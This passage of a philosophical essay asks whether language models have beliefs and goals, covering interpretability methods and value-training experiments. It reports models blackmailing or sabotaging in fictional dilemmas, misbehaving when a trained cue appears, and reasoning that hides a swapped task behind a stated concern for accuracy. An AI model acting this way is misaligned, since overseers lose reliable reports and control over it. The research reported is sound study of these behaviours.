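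This training gives the model a goal by Butlin's standard but does not settle which outcome the goal is for. A high rating usually goes with a correct answer, a satisfied user and a finished task. On the anticipatory account, we would have to find out which of these the model foresees and steers towards. Researchers have seen something like this on a small scale in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model wrote a line of verse, features for possible rhyming words were active, and it then wrote a line that led to one of those words, which was the outcome it had anticipated.

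Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have robust internal representations. They consider it an open question whether models also have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. The answer matters most for *interpretationism*, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that a good explanation should predict accurately, apply to a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. Someone's desire for coffee explains their behaviour well by these criteria, but an apple's desire to fall does not, because we can only tell when it wants to fall by seeing it fall.

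Coding agents seem to meet the criteria. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. It is hard to predict what they will do next without considering what they are trying to achieve. But Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for doubt: the user supplies the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. The first reason is weak, since an employee can also take on a goal set by someone else.

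They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does. One answer is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own goals, so one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs. This explanation risks having the same problem as the apple's desire, because almost any output will fit it unless one can say in advance what would please a given user.

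### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald offer a separate argument that models have intentions, based on the names that models invent. They start with the opposing view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or desires. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because it has the right causal connection to a word that a person wrote. Lederman and Mahowald think this can also explain how words refer in most new sentences that a model writes, since the words come from its training data and the model has learned to combine them in ways people can understand.

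The explanation does not work for new names. When GPT-4 had to choose a historical figure and invent a name for that person, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no text in the training data uses it for him. On a standard theory, a name can be introduced only if someone intends to use it for a particular thing. If GPT-4 had no intentions, someone else must have had the intention that gave this name its referent.

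Lederman and Mahowald consider four possible sources of meaning for a model's words. The people who rated the model's answers during training are unlikely to be the source, because a model without that training could probably do the task too. The developers might have intended the model's words to have meaning, but the same model built only to measure how probable sentences are would write the same story. The user might have intended the new name to refer to whomever the story described, but the request could also have been generated at random. Lederman and Mahowald find the fourth candidate, the reader, the most promising, but think it gives meaning to too much. If a frog's croak happened to sound like "rain" and always came the night before rain, readers could learn from it, but the frog would not have said anything.

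They conclude that the example is some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The strength of this evidence depends partly on what happened inside the model. GPT-4 may have selected Robespierre and then described him, or it may have produced a story that readers recognise as his. Researchers could look for a feature for Robespierre that is active before the new name appears, replace it with one for Danton, and see whether the story changes to fit Danton.

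### Do the outputs mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that meaning requires intentions but deny that language models have the right ones. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes an animal is stuck there. If the object is actually a baseball bat, what she said is false, even if everyone who hears her thinks of the baseball bat. Her intention, which need not be a conscious thought, determines what she said. For her to have that intention, it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to speak.

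Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model could play this role. Its tokens often do not match meaningful units of language, and "bat" receives the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Its network could also process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in the network would indicate which kind of data it was processing. If the model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together. Readers still learn things from its outputs because they pretend that a competent speaker wrote them, as someone might do with a trail left by an ant in the sand.

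The point about "bat" applies only to the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that later layers use the context, so the model can distinguish the animal from the sports equipment. The network's inability to identify what kind of data it has doesn't seem decisive either. Cells in the visual cortex receive only electrical signals, with no label showing that the signals started in the eye.

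Some philosophers and linguists reply that a word's meaning depends largely on its history. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe a student, Lucy, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false claim on a website. She can still refer to him because she learned the name from people who used it for him. They suggest that a language model might refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do, since someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

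Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the comparison with photocopying. Imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English in the same order, but with completely different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same weights and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that the model does not respond to meaning at all. But if this showed that the model's outputs are meaningless, it would show the same of photocopies, which they agree are meaningful, since a photocopier would also produce the same pages in that community. They can still reply that a photocopier leaves the text unchanged, while a language model puts words together in new ways.

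A language model's internal states may be about something even if its outputs are meaningless. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to a person who recites French sentences without knowing the language. It may be unclear whether the sentences mean anything when this person says them, but the person clearly has beliefs and desires.

### Logging what a system believes and wants

Chalmers proposes that researchers look for these attitudes directly. The long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of what a system believes and wants. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Each entry needs both a complete content and an attitude towards it. Researchers who find only that concepts for killing and humans are active can't tell whether the system is representing that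 it should kill humans or that it should not. If they find a complete content, such as that there will be a war, they still need to know whether the system expects a war or wants one.

| Method | What it can show about beliefs | What it can show about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | where a network stores a fact, and how to change it | nothing so far |
| Probes | whether the network represents a statement that researchers can check | little, unless researchers already know the goal |
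| Sparse autoencoders | which concepts are active | possibly a relevant concept or trait, but not clearly a goal |
| Written reasoning | beliefs that the model puts into words | goals that the model puts into words |

In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a network's activations and then restore some of them to see which ones bring back the right answer. They used this method to find where a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, then changed the stored location to Rome. The edited model produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked which tower Rome has.

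Training a probe requires examples with known answers. Researchers can look at an Othello game and see which squares hold black discs, but they have no similar way to check what goals a model has. They can probe for a goal that they put in the prompt, as in the study of a language model on a grid, but that may show only that the model represents its instructions.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. The largest list for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, with about 100 active at a time. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model talk about the bridge constantly. An advantage over probes is that researchers do not have to decide in advance what to look for. Another entry was active when the model flattered someone, but Chalmers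 points out that a system can flatter people without having flattery as a goal.

Written reasoning can state a model's goals outright, though it may be incomplete or misrepresent what led to the answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to a source text they have to work from. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning on the test sources, and 96.7% on safety and social topics, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Someone who read only the reasoning would see a responsible concern about accuracy. They would also need to see the original instruction to notice that the model had replaced its task with another.

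The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of it, several incompatible sets may make equally good sense. The log would then depend on the interpreter's choices. For the corridor robot, one interpreter could write "coins" in the log wherever another wrote "round yellow things".

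Besides behaviour, Chalmers would use the network's inner workings, history and surroundings, which can rule out many interpretations. If the robot had never stored anything that distinguished coins from discs, a log that mentioned coins would be hard to defend. Chalmers also suggests using descriptions where the exact reference is uncertain, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". The robot's log could use "the thing that makes the counter register". That may be accurate, but the designers still wouldn't know what the robot would do if the counter changed. According to the abstract, researchers must either give up the interpretationist approach or defend stricter rules for choosing between interpretations.

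### What trained values are about

Recent experiments on training values into language models give some evidence about which interpretation fits. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail someone or sabotage research to reach its goal. Training the model on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

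However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour on the test just as much and gave better results in an audit. One explanation is that the first training set taught the model to refuse in a certain kind of story, while the second taught it something closer to acting ethically. The cases in the first set fit both refusing in such stories and acting ethically equally well, just as the robot's 100 runs fit several goals.

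A model might also have the broader value but not see that it applies. Kutasov and colleagues think that the original model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. That would make sense if training had taught the model how Claude behaves and it did not take the character to be Claude. The value would then be partly about Claude in particular, and the model would have been mistaken about who it was supposed to be.

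Li and colleagues show that the same examples of behaviour can teach models different broader preferences, depending on their earlier training. They first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, by the value of affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

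A backward-looking account can explain this difference if it includes both the documents and the examples in each model's history. If only the cheese examples counted, the two models should have the same value. A better test would make the two values conflict, for example by offering each model a choice between an expensive American car and a cheap foreign one. If the models consistently chose differently, that would be better evidence that one values affordability and the other values American things.

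Stating a reason can also spread a behaviour to new contexts without giving the model a matching value. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to put its answers to maths questions in a box. It then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, this rose to 94.5%. But a sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for that. The model may partly have learned to box its answer after a certain kind of opening sentence.

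Their experiment on animal welfare is closer to training a value. They trained one model on answers that gave animal suffering as a reason, and another on answers that gave the same advice for ordinary practical reasons. The first model showed more concern for animals in new situations and still answered coding questions normally. Since the advice was the same, the stated reasons probably made the difference.

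A trained value may also depend on a cue that ordinary tests leave out. Developers sometimes train a model on bad behaviour together with an instruction that asks for it, hoping that the model will behave well without the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained this way with the instruction present. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when its training answers came from a model that had not reasoned first, 6.3% when they came from a model that had, and 3.1% when the training also included the reasoning. Tests without the instruction may not distinguish a model that behaves badly only when it sees the cue from one that values behaving well in general.
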